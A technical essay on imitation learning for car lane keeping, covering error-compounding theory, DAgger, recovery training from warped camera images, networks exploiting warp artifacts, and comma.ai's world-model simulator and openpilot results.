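*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a car in a racing game that learned to steer from a person's driving. The car failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of additional data brought the failures near zero. Neither underfitting nor overfitting explained this, because a simple linear model could predict the steering well enough, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error.

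Lane keeping fits the assumptions of the bound poorly in two respects. The first is that a car is lost for good after one mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derive a gentler bound:

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. However, ε now means the error in situations that the learned controller brings about. Ordinary recordings do not contain these situations, and the researchers' method, DAgger, is designed to collect them.

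Bagnell makes a related suggestion that T should stand for how long a mistake can keep having effects. With the gain and damping in the table's fourth row, an offset shrinks to a twentieth of its size in about 5 seconds, so T is about 150 images. If the system doesn't respond to offset at all, the effect of a mistake never fades, and T is the whole drive, or 108,000 images for an hour of driving.

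The theory also fits steering poorly because it counts each action as either right or wrong. Steering commands are continuous, and a network almost never matches the driver's exactly. If any mismatch counts as wrong, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure how far an action is from the expert's instead of whether it is identical. Their main result is worse than the quadratic bound, even though they start from a favourable case, in which the system is exponentially stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control. In an exponentially stable system, the effect of any disturbance stays within a limit that starts at a fixed multiple of the disturbance and shrinks by a constant factor each step.

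They nevertheless construct problems in which the error in use grows like 1.05^T times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The 1.05 comes from their construction and is not an estimate for any real vehicle.

A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let x be the deviation from the expert's path:

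next x = s × ρ × x + command

The learner knows that ρ is, say, 1.1, but not whether s is +1 or −1. A smooth controller near x = 0 behaves like a fixed gain, command = k × x, and no fixed gain works for both signs. For example, k = −1.1 removes the deviation in one step if s is +1, but multiplies it by −2.2 at every step if s is −1.

This simplified system is unstable if left alone. The full proof uses two stable systems, each with two directions of movement. The expert recordings show only one direction, in which both systems and both experts behave identically. In the other direction, the two systems need different responses. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but the learner has to copy the expert in the recorded direction, and any fixed gain that does so makes one of the systems unstable in the unrecorded direction.

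The result depends on several conditions:

- the learner does not know how the system responds to commands, and has only the expert's recordings
- the controller's output varies smoothly with the current state and does not depend on earlier states
- any randomness in its output is the same in every state
- the recordings cover too narrow a range of situations

If the system is unstable on its own, the worst-case error grows exponentially for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, regardless of the restrictions on the controller.

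Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult system. During training, the learned controllers' error on held-out expert data fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Random commands did better than every learned controller because the system's own stability kept undoing the effects of random ones.

### Broader data, richer controllers and longer commitments

Plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for smooth controllers and an expert who reliably recovers, even when the system is unstable on its own. For lane keeping, this agrees with the regression formula above, in which a wider spread of offsets gives a more precise estimate of the gain.

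In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, but record the action that the expert intended. This deliberately spreads out the recorded positions, so the network learns the right response to disturbed positions too. They prove that, with an even mix of disturbed and undisturbed recordings, the error in use grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

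Training a simulated running robot on the intended actions improved its performance, while training it on the noisy ones was catastrophic. A single round of such recordings did about as well as methods that repeatedly collect data from the learner's own attempts.

Steering noise that changed with every image would mostly average out in a car, so engineers would have to hold each disturbance for longer. An extra curvature of 0.0005 per metre for one second moves the example car 23 cm sideways and leaves it pointing 0.9 degrees off. The driver then has about 1.4 seconds to correct before the car crosses the line. Recording such corrections would produce useful training data, but the procedure is better suited to a test track than to a public road.

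A richer controller can avoid the worst case in other ways. If it has memory, it can work out the unknown sign by comparing its last command with the result. A controller that chooses randomly between opposite responses will usually find the right one soon. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, diffusion networks did better than networks trained on squared error. But the sign of a car's steering is known, and random steering is hardly acceptable at 30 m/s. Memory is more practical, but it brings back the copying problem described earlier.

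Another proposal is action chunking, in which the network outputs several actions at once and the system carries them out before taking a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that fairly short chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own. The system must carry out the sequence without new feedback, not just predict it. Chunking failed badly in the simulated running robot, which is not stable on its own.

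A car does not meet the stability condition, because an offset does not fade unless the steering corrects it. NVIDIA's network outputs a long path, but the system is not chunking in this sense if it replaces that path at every new image.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) also question why chunking works in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They trained networks on 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A controller that chose one action at a time from an older image did at least as well as one that carried out whole chunks. In some other settings, chunking had a further benefit, similar to that of combining several networks.

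Steering from older images adds delay. In the two-equation model, the example controller's swings start to grow once its total delay reaches about 0.7 seconds, or 20 images. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors and found that neither carrying out the rest of the chunk nor letting the network choose again consistently made them shrink.

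### How far the worst cases apply to lane keeping

A car falls between the theory's stable and unstable systems because, without steering correction, it neither returns to the lane centre nor moves away from it exponentially. A fixed heading error makes the offset grow in proportion to time, and a fixed curvature error makes it grow with the square of time. Exponential growth requires feedback that increases the error, as in the last row of the table.

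Lane keeping also mostly lacks the unknown dynamics that the exponential result depends on. Engineers know that steering left moves the car left, and roughly by how much. A controller with k = 0.001 and d = 0.063 remains stable in the two-equation model even if the car responds twice as strongly as expected, although the delay it can tolerate falls from 0.7 to about 0.4 seconds. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the learned controller and the system are stable together, the error in use is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the drive. A good gain therefore rules out both quadratic and exponential growth.

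The gain k remains uncertain because a network that takes images as input does not have a single value of it. Training determines the network's response to road curvature well, because curvature varies widely in the recordings, but it only loosely determines the response to offset, which varies little, much like the hidden direction in the proof. The same network might correct firmly on a freshly painted motorway, correct weakly where markings are worn, and steer the wrong way when the car is 70 cm off centre.

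The network might also generalise well, since some networks trained without recovery examples do steer back to the lane in tests. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes low error on recordings as only "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of driving ability. Engineers can examine the gain more directly by giving the network images from several known offsets and plotting the commanded curvature against the offset. A slope that is near zero or has the wrong sign anywhere within the 0.85 m margin is a warning of drift that an average over ordinary driving would hide.

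## Recovery examples made from altered images

An image recorded at the lane centre shows most of what the camera would have seen from half a metre to the left. Software can shift the image to imitate that position, and a formula can supply the steering that would return the car to the centre. One recorded frame can then yield many off-centre examples without anyone having to drive off-centre. But altering an image leaves traces in it, and a network can learn to steer by those traces instead of the road.

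### Fifteen examples from one image

The first version of ALVINN learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. They took about six hours to generate, and if the drawn roads curved less than the real one, the network steered poorly in sharp bends. In 1991 Pomerleau replaced the drawings with live camera images from a converted Chevrolet van while a person drove it, a method he set out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Each training cycle had five steps:

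1. The computer reduced one camera image to 30 by 32 pixels.
2. It shifted the image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 m, so the furthest copies showed the van 1.75 m out of place.
3. It took the direction in which the person was steering and corrected it for the displacement in each copy.
4. It put the 15 images into a buffer of 200 scenes, replacing the 10 scenes with the lowest error and 5 random ones.
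5. It trained the network with one pass through the whole buffer.

About 50 cycles were enough, which took five minutes at 4 mph. Fifty camera images had become 750 examples.

Without the buffer, a long straight road would fill the training data with nearly identical scenes, and the network would lose what it had learned about bends. Removing the lowest-error scenes drops those the network already handles. Random removals are needed because the driver sometimes makes mistakes. A scene with a wrong steering label keeps a high error as long as the network steers correctly, so if only low-error scenes were removed, it would stay in the buffer until the network had learned the mistake.

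Pomerleau soon added rotations. The version in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* used random shifts of up to 1.25 m and turned the view by up to 6 degrees. For his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), he trained three networks on 150 m of a paved bicycle path and let each drive a different 100 m of it. The network trained only on unaltered images soon ran off the right-hand side. The network trained with altered copies as well kept the van on the path, on average 29 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 63 cm. These figures fell to 3 cm and 15 cm for the third network, which was also trained with the buffer.

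All three networks trained on the same number of images, so the improvement came from greater variety in the images. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning to recover, because the training stretch ended in a long right-hand bend and Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to overlearning that bend.

### Three cameras and a flat world

For NVIDIA's 2016 system, Bojarski and colleagues used the left and right cameras behind the windscreen to get real images from two off-centre positions. Software made all other views from the nearest camera's image. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. Under that assumption, the geometry for a sideways shift is simple:

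sideways movement in pixels = rows below the horizon × shift / camera height

If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the shift is 0.5 m, a patch of road 30 rows below the horizon moves 10 pixels, while road close to the horizon hardly moves. The software imitates a heading error by moving every pixel sideways by the same amount, about four pixels per degree at the resolution of NVIDIA's later system.

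The team drew the size of each shift and rotation from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. If the standard deviation of drivers' position in the lane is 20 cm, the standard deviation of the shifts is 40 cm, and about 1 altered image in 30 shows the example car at or over a lane line. The earlier estimate for ordinary recordings was about 1 image in 47,000.

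An early test showed why the rotations matter. NVIDIA had to wait a year for a car that a computer could steer, so the team first tried the method on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on an off-road path. Bojarski and colleagues recount that the robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that the network had learned to correct shifts but not rotations. After they added rotated views with matching steering corrections, the robot could drive on the path.

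They give no measurements, but the explanation fits the equations of motion. Every correction of an offset turns the vehicle, so a network trained only on shifted views soon receives a rotated one. If the network responds to the offset alone, the steering has no damping, and any steering delay makes the vehicle's swings grow.

### What a two-second label teaches

In the 2016 system, the label for an altered image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. Bojarski and colleagues give no formula, but Pomerleau does. His method, pure pursuit, picks a point in the middle of the road at a distance L ahead and steers along the single arc that reaches it. If the car would miss that point by a distance m when driving straight on, then

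curvature = 2m / (L² + m²)

Pomerleau set L to the distance the vehicle covers in two to three seconds. The example car travels 60 m in two seconds. If it is 0.5 m off centre on a straight road and parallel to the lane, the label is 2 × 0.5 / (60² + 0.5²), or about 0.00028 per metre, which is a very gentle bend with a radius of 3,600 m.

The arc brings the car to the lane centre after two seconds, but by then it has turned the car by 60 × 0.00028 = 0.0167 radians, or nearly 1 degree. If the car drove straight on from there, it would cross the opposite line 1.7 seconds later. No single arc can correct both position and direction. Correcting both in two seconds would require steering towards the centre for one second and back for the next, with a curvature of 0.00056 per metre each way. A network that outputs a path can represent this manoeuvre directly, while one that outputs a curvature gives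 only the curvature at its start.

In use, the car never completes the arc, because the network issues a new command at the next image. For small angles, a network that reproduced these labels perfectly would follow the rule

commanded curvature = road curvature − (2/L²) × offset − (2/L) × heading error

This is the controller from the previous section, with a gain of 0.00056 on the offset and 0.033 on the heading error. Starting 0.5 m from the centre, the example car is still 25 cm off after two seconds. It reaches the centre after 4.7 seconds and overshoots by about 2 cm.

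The return time therefore sets the gain. The table shows the effect at 30 m/s, again with a constant steering error of 0.0001 per metre.

| Return time used for the label | Curvature label from 0.5 m off | Where the constant error leaves the car | Delay at which swings start to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0011 per metre | 4.5 cm off centre | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 0.00028 per metre | 18 cm off centre | 1.0 seconds |
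| 3 seconds | 0.00012 per metre | 40 cm off centre | 1.6 seconds |

The network learns this recovery from a formula, not a driver. People often ignore an offset of 10 cm, but the formula always corrects it. For large offsets, the formula is closer to human steering. In an earlier experiment that Pomerleau cites, drivers displaced by one metre at 50 km/h steered back along arcs with radii of 511 to 1,194 m, and he calculates a radius of 594 m for the formula.

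A written recovery rule helps safety assurance because engineers can check its gain and damping before training starts. They still have to show that the trained network follows the rule on real images.

### Recording real recoveries

Pomerleau first thought of having the driver swerve so that the network could learn from the recovery, but he rejected the idea. Someone would have to switch learning off while the car swerved and on again while it recovered, or the network would also learn to leave the road. The driver would also have to repeat the swerves in many different conditions, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

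Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues analysed, is for software to add noise to the steering while a person drives. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot training, describes a 2017 method of this kind called DART.

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), Codevilla, Müller and colleagues used slower disturbances that imitate a gradual drift. They too used only the driver's own steering as the label.

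"End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning" reports that an earlier attempt with a three-camera arrangement like NVIDIA's produced networks that were not robust enough. Its training data from the CARLA simulator consisted of two hours of driving, about 12 minutes of which contained noise. A network trained on all of it completed 88% of its test drives in the training town and 64% in a new one. A network trained without the noisy minutes completed 56% and 22%. On a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, leaving out the noisy data raised the average number of interventions per run from 0.67 to 8.67.

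These are large effects for so little data, but the comparison is not a fair test of altered images. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees away from the centre, far more than a lane keeping system normally has to correct, and the team made no shifted or rotated copies to cover the smaller deviations in between. The results don't show how much adding noise would improve NVIDIA's full method.

Noise also has drawbacks. The researchers found driving against strong noise "quite exhausting". Drivers also react late. In the published example, the car drifts for about a second before the driver responds, so the images from that second are paired with steering that does not yet correct the drift.

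Zhang and colleagues explain that some drives should stay free of noise because a vehicle's response is not perfectly linear. Noise therefore also shifts the vehicle's average path, and a network trained only on disturbed drives learns an error that fitting the data more closely cannot remove. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) cautions that when an expert's actions depend on the past, as a human driver's do, the recorded history also contains the disturbances, which can obscure what the expert intended.

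### Steering by the distortion

The flat-ground assumption works for paint on the road but fails for anything that stands up. The foot of a lamp post is on the ground, so the software moves it correctly. The software treats pixels higher up the post as road further away, so it moves them less, and at camera height it doesn't move them at all. As a result, the post leans below camera height, with a slope equal to the shift divided by the camera height. With a camera at 1.5 m, a shift of 0.5 m tilts every post by 18 degrees, whatever its distance. The tilt shows the size and direction of the shift, sometimes more clearly than a worn lane line does.

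In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues wrote that such distortions "don't pose a big problem for network training". Pomerleau had earlier had trouble with a similar distortion. Shifting an image leaves an empty strip at one edge, and his first method of filling it smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by it and then drove poorly on the road, where there was no smear. After he changed the software to extend the markings along the vehicle's direction of travel, the average steering error on 100 real, unaltered images fell by 37%.

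Altered copies can also reinforce a misleading cue in the original scene. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Each shifted copy had moved the ditch together with the road, so the copies did not help the network distinguish the two.

NVIDIA's case was harder to spot. Its simulator, which shifts recorded video frames, had long predicted performance on real roads well. In mid-2019 the average distance between failures in the simulator kept rising, but the car became less stable on the road. One clue was that the tests accidentally included recordings of lane changes, and networks trained only to stay in their lane followed them perfectly.

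Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the networks were following the path with the least distortion. At that time the training target was the path the human had driven. An image is undistorted only on that path, so steering until the distortion disappears gives the right answer for every altered training image. This rule also works in the simulator, even during a lane change. On a real road, every image is undistorted, so a network that relies on the rule gets no signal to correct its steering, and the car drifts. The networks picked up such cues even in artificial scenes that really were flat, apparently from pixel-level effects that people cannot see.

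### NVIDIA's left and right test

To measure the problem, the team drove the same motorway route twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge. They then ran the network in the simulator on each recording. A network that steers by the road should drive in the same position both times, while one that steers by the distortion will stay close to whichever path the human drove. The score, which they call model affinity to perturbation artifacts, is

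score = ½ × | (y_L − y_avg) / h_L + (y_R − y_avg) / h_R | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average offsets on the left and right recordings, y_avg is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's average offsets. Offsets to the left are positive. If the human drove 1 m to the left and then 1 m to the right, and the network drove 0.5 m to the left and then 0.5 m to the right, then y_avg is zero and the score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) × 100% = 50%.

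Subtracting the mean removes any constant bias. If the same network also drifted 0.2 m to the left in both runs, its offsets would be 0.7 m and −0.3 m, and the score would still be 50%. A network can therefore score zero without driving in the centre, or even driving well.

Networks trained on driven paths and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%. After the team changed the target to the lane centre, scores fell below 5%. The team reports that these networks drove excellently on the road. The change works because drivers wander around the lane centre, so the undistorted position is no longer reliably the correct one. Choosing one of the three cameras at random for each training example varies the distortions further.

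A rough model suggests that the new target weakens the shortcut without removing it. Suppose a network can read the artificial shift exactly from the distortion, and can read its offset from the road with a typical error of e centimetres. If drivers wander by 20 cm, the smallest squared error comes from giving the distortion a weight of

e² / (e² + 20²)

In this model the weight is also the network's score. It is 5% when e is about 4.6 cm, 20% when e is 10 cm and 50% when e is 20 cm. A network that scores low on a well-marked motorway may therefore score higher on a road with faint markings, where the distortion is more useful to it.

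### Limiting what the network passes on

comma.ai ran into the same problem in 2021. Its simulator also replayed real video and warped each frame as if the whole scene lay flat on the road. The company let the simulated car drift and trained the network to predict the human driver's path from the new position. The networks recovered well in the simulator. On real roads they behaved as if the car were always on the ideal path and never corrected a mistake. The company called them "cheaters".

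comma.ai kept the driven path as the target and split the network in two. The first part reduces the images to 1,024 numbers, and the second turns these into a path. The company trained the first part only on unaltered recordings and penalised it for the amount of information in its output. Without the penalty, the numbers still contained information about how far an image had been warped. The company then froze the first part and trained a new second part in the simulator. The resulting network worked in simulation and on the road.

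A later version limits the information by adding random noise to the numbers during training. According to Goff and colleagues, each number can then carry at most

½ × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits

A signal three times as powerful as the noise gives one bit. The total limit is roughly 700 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour image of 209 by 65 pixels takes about 326,000 bits.

Even so, the limit alone cannot keep the shift from being encoded, because a shift of up to 1 m either way, recorded to the nearest 10 cm, takes fewer than five bits. The order of training probably matters more, because encoding distortion does not help a first part that trains only on unaltered images. The limit may also be a drawback if rare but useful details, such as temporary road markings, have to fit within the same bits.

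comma.ai later replaced the flat ground with an estimated distance for every pixel, and shipped steering trained this way in openpilot 0.8.15. This reduces the distortion of upright objects. However, Goff and colleagues still list errors in the estimated distances, areas hidden from the original camera and wrong reflections at night, and some of these traces still reveal the shift. The company has since moved to a world model, which generates the images instead of warping recorded ones.

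### Tests that share the transform

NVIDIA's simulator altered its test images in the same way as the training images, so a higher score could mean that a network had become better at steering by the road or better at steering by the distortion. Testing on separate recordings, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not settle which, because the same software alters those recordings too. A test that alters images the same way as training is therefore not independent evidence that the car will recover on a real road.

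Checking the transform helps only partly. Bojarski and colleagues moved a camera between two known positions, transformed one image to match the other and subtracted them. A difference near zero showed that the geometry was right, but it can still contain effects too small for people to see, and their networks had exploited such effects.

Better rendering reduces the distortion but has limits. Many recent systems use Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged coloured shapes and renders it from new positions. *SimScale* (2025) uses it to show a car off its recorded path and adds a path for it to follow from there. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found such images realistic enough within 0.6 m of the recorded path. The example car has 0.85 m to spare, so the last 25 cm before the line, where recovery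 matters most, would fall outside that range. *Argus* (2026) allows up to 4 m on either side before it ends a simulated drive. *SimVTA* (2026) notes that the usual quality measures assess only the recorded viewpoints, which need no alteration.

*RAP* (2025) instead draws each scene from its labelled 3D contents, so a shifted view need not contain stretched pixels. The network must then apply what it learned from drawings to camera images, which was a weakness of ALVINN's first training scheme.

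A more independent test uses images from a different source. Goff and colleagues test their networks on the road and in MetaDrive, a simulator with its own computer-drawn graphics. *Cam2Sim* (2026) can run NVIDIA's 2016 network design on Gaussian-splatting images, which do not depend on the flat-ground transform. A network that has learned to rely on flat-ground distortion would have no advantage in either simulator, though each simulator has its own flaws.

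The same caution applies when engineers measure the gain by giving the network images from several known offsets. If software has shifted those images, a network that steers by the distortion can still show adequate gain. Engineers can avoid this by mounting cameras at the centre and half a metre to either side, then recording a drive not used in training. These unaltered images show how the network responds at three real offsets. If the gain is much lower than on shifted copies of the centre image, the network has learned to steer by the alteration.

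## Training on the controller's own mistakes

With altered images, the controller learns to recover from positions that engineers choose in advance. In use, its own errors, the steering delay and the wind may put the car in other positions. On-policy training therefore lets the learned controller steer, records the situations it gets into, and adds them to the training data with the correct steering for each.

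### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. An expert drives, and a first network trains on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and software saves every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
4. A new network trains on all the data collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the network that does best in validation.

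In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions during step 2, because a poor network gets into situations that a better one will never reach.

The guarantee has the same form as the gentler bound given earlier:

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a constant

As before, u is the most harm that one mistake can cause, and T is the number of decisions. The error ε is now the average error, over the situations from all rounds, of the best single network chosen with hindsight. The bound holds for at least one network in the sequence once the number of rounds reaches roughly u × T.

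It also requires that the expert can label any situation that comes up and that the training error is strongly convex in the network's weights, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A suitably penalised linear model meets the second condition, but a deep network does not. ε is small only if some network can predict the expert's action from its inputs, so further rounds do not help on a road where the camera image doesn't show the lane.

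The driving experiment used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A linear controller received the screen image, reduced to 25 by 19 pixels, and steered five times a second at constant speed. A person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because most of the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With an older on-policy method, which switched randomly between controllers, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

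### Expert labels on real roads

When the kart fell, the game put it back on the track. On a road, step 2 means letting a partly trained network steer a real car. With a heading error of 1 degree, the example car crosses the line after 1.6 seconds.

Step 3 is hard too. If the example car is half a metre off centre and parallel to the lane, the two-second correction from the previous section has a curvature of 0.00028 per metre. For a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase, that is a front wheel angle of about 0.04 degrees. Nobody can read an angle that small off a video. A person turning a disconnected steering wheel during the drive would do little better, because people steer by watching how the car responds to them, and here the network is steering.

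Each round also needs new drives, new labels and a new network. Goff and colleagues call on-policy learning in the real world "costly and impractical".

### Takeovers as a substitute

Drivers of cars with lane centring already correct the system when they take over the steering. HG-DAgger, a 2019 method, trains the network on a person's steering during takeovers like these, and the person decides when to intervene and when to hand back control. comma.ai would like to use such data, and *Autonomy* lists learning from disengagements as a future goal.

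Takeovers are a biased sample of the controller's mistakes. Most drivers tolerate an offset of 10 or 20 cm, so takeovers contain almost no information about the controller's gain near the lane centre. Drivers also take over for other reasons, such as to leave the motorway, and a training program that counts every takeover as a correction will also learn from those takeovers.

The timing of the takeover adds another bias. If the example car has a heading error of 1 degree, it drifts sideways at 0.52 m/s. A driver who notices the drift at 30 cm and needs a second to act takes over at 82 cm, just before the car reaches the line. The recording then shows how to recover at the edge of the lane, but it has no correct steering for the preceding second and a half, when a small correction would have been enough. A nervous driver who takes over at 15 cm causes the opposite problem, because the network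 never reaches the larger offsets.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) studied takeover timing in CARLA, a driving simulator where a program can play the expert. Collisions accounted for about 80% of the network's failed routes. When the expert program predicts a collision, it calculates the next few seconds of driving. The network stays in control if emergency braking would prevent the collision. The expert takes over if braking is no longer enough but swerving or a different speed would work.

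In a separate set of drives, the researchers let the network fail, then labelled the moments before each failure with steering and speed that would have avoided it. They allowed the expert to consider only road users within the network's field of view, and discarded labels for collisions whose cause the network could not yet have seen.

The retrained network completed 73% of the routes in a standard test, up from 67%, and 63% of unfamiliar scenarios, up from 55%. Leaving out the well-timed takeovers lowered the first figure by 7.7 percentage points, and leaving out the labelled moments before failures and takeovers lowered it by 5.6. A version with earlier, simpler takeover rules collected about three times as many examples and completed only 67%. The timing of the takeovers therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the comparison also changed the expert. (Changing the expert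 alone brought no improvement.)

These results concern collisions in a simulator, so they are little evidence of how large the effect would be in lane keeping. The rule would be easy to adapt. If steering took effect at once and could produce a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a program could stop the 0.52 m/s drift within 5 cm. In simulation, the program could leave the network in control until the car was about 80 cm off centre and label every position on the way there.

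### A planner with access to the future

comma.ai's 2025 method takes the person out of the labelling step. Goff and colleagues build the simulator from recorded driving and use a second network, the planner, as the expert. One simulated drive works as follows:

1. The simulator loads two seconds of a recording, plus one second from later in the same recording, up to seven seconds ahead.
2. The controller in training receives the images and outputs a curvature.
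3. A vehicle model, which includes steering delay and wind, calculates where the car goes.
4. The simulator produces the image from the new position.
5. The planner calculates a path from the car's current position to where the human driver was in the later second. The vehicle model converts this path into a curvature, which becomes the label.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the simulated drive reaches the later second. The controller then trains on the labels, and new drives start with the updated version.

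This is close to DAgger, except that the human expert drives only once, in the original recording.

A planner trained only on the past would have the same weakness as plain imitation. It would carry straight on from a 10 cm offset, as most drivers do. The planner therefore also receives the car's position a few seconds later, and its path has to lead there. The researchers call this "recovery pressure".

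How hard the planner steers depends on how far ahead in time that position is. Suppose the example car is half a metre off centre on a straight road, and the human driver was centred at the later moment. Steering towards the centre for half the time and back for the other half takes a curvature of 0.00056 per metre if two seconds remain, but only 0.00014 if four remain and about 0.00005 if seven remain. The controller has no access to the later moment, so it learns something like an average of these responses. Its gain results from the training settings and the recordings, not from a formula chosen in advance, so engineers have to measure it after training.

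The planner also returns the car to where the human driver was, which may not be the lane centre. Habits that drivers share, such as keeping to the right or cutting bends, therefore remain in the labels.

### Five tests out of 24

Goff and colleagues compared three controllers. They trained one by plain imitation and each of the other two on its own simulated drives. One simulator produced camera images by warping recorded ones. The other generated them with a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from past images and the car's motion.

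The tests ran in MetaDrive, the separate simulator with computer-drawn graphics. In 24 of them the car started slightly out of position, on straights and in bends, and had to settle where a human driver would. Another 20 tested lane changes. The researchers also ran an open-loop test, measuring how far each controller's predicted path was from the human driver's in 1,500 held-out recordings.

| | Plain imitation | Own drives, warped images | Own drives, world model |
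|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open-loop path error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

Of the three controllers, the one with the lowest open-loop error drifts, and it failed 19 of the 24 lane tests. A likely reason is that human drivers leave most small offsets alone, so a controller that corrects them differs from the recordings, which raises its open-loop error.

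Because MetaDrive draws its own images, the two successful controllers cannot have passed by exploiting flaws in the simulators they were trained in. But the tests were few and fairly easy. If the 24 scenarios were a random sample of such situations, a controller that fails 12% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all of them.

### Time engaged

comma.ai gave both on-policy controllers to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. The users made 47,047 trips with the controller trained on warped images and had it engaged for 27.6% of the time and 48.1% of the distance. With the world-model controller they made 40,026 trips, and the figures were 29.9% and 52.5%.

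Openpilot's share of distance exceeds its share of time because people use it on faster roads. The figures imply the cars travelled about two and a half times as fast with it engaged as without it. Users therefore chose where it drove, presumably picking roads where it works well.

Time engaged is a reasonable measure of usefulness, since people switch off steering that annoys them, but it is a poor measure of safety. It does not show how often the driver's steering kept the car in its lane, and it counts time equally whether or not the driver is watching the road. The 414.6 million miles reported on comma.ai's home page, *make driving chill*, have the same limitation. Using that figure to measure safety would also require a count of failures and a record of who was steering.

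The system can also be engaged right up to a crash. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US road safety agency is investigating openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. A Chinese report, *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (凤凰网, 2026), says the investigation began on 21 September and covers about 30,000 devices. It cautions that the inquiry is preliminary and that a device that was powered on was not necessarily controlling the car. The suspected fault is a failure to respond to vehicles ahead, which concerns speed control more than lane keeping.

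### From warped images to a learned simulator

comma.ai introduced the method to its product in stages. Before *openpilot 0.10*, the hand-tuned optimiser mentioned earlier still supplied the training labels. Version 0.10 replaced the optimiser with the planner but kept the warped images. With *openpilot 0.11*, in 2026, the images come from the world model too.

The new world model has 2 billion weights and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, or about 42,000 hours. It generates five images per simulated second, each consisting of a narrow and a wide view. One graphics processor produces 12.2 images a second, so it can simulate a seven-second drive in about three seconds.

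During these drives, the simulator varies the steering delay, makes the software's compensation for it slightly wrong, pushes the car sideways and adds steering errors. The release notes call this noise "essential" to making the controller robust in the real world. A sideways acceleration of 0.09 m/s² would have the same effect as the constant steering error in the earlier example, which moved an uncorrected car over the line in 4.3 seconds. If delay makes the steering swing from side to side, the training data includes those swings with labels that damp them. Steering delay differs between real cars, so since version 0.10 openpilot has also estimated the delay while driving and used that estimate to steer.

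The disturbances used to start at full strength, with the car already out of position. According to *openpilot 0.10.3*, they now start from zero, which training with the world model requires. This is probably because each simulated drive begins with real images, recorded with the car where the human driver had it.

A world model can also drift. It learns to predict one image from real past images, but in a simulation it has to continue from images it has generated, so its errors can build up. Goff and colleagues countered this by adding noise to the past images in 30% of the training examples while labeling those images as clean in the network's input, which they found essential. But Schäfer wrote in *Autonomy* that longer simulations can diverge, and proposed training the world model on whole simulated sequences.

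### Commanding half a metre and getting less

The controller can learn to recover from an offset only if the simulated images show that offset. Goff and colleagues tested this by commanding a smooth deviation of half a metre to the left or right over 25 images (five seconds) and then letting the car return. A separate network estimated the deviation from the generated images. On average over 1,500 simulated drives, the images showed only part of the commanded deviation.

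Suppose, for illustration, that the images show 35 cm when the vehicle model has the car 50 cm off centre. The effect depends on where the label comes from:

- If the planner corrects the full 50 cm, the controller learns to answer a visible offset of 35 cm with the steering for 50 cm. On the road its gain is then about 40% too high, which keeps the car closer to the centre but lowers the delay it can tolerate.
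- If the planner goes by the images, the label matches what the controller receives. However, the controller then gets no practice with the largest offsets, and a commanded 85 cm looks like 60 cm.

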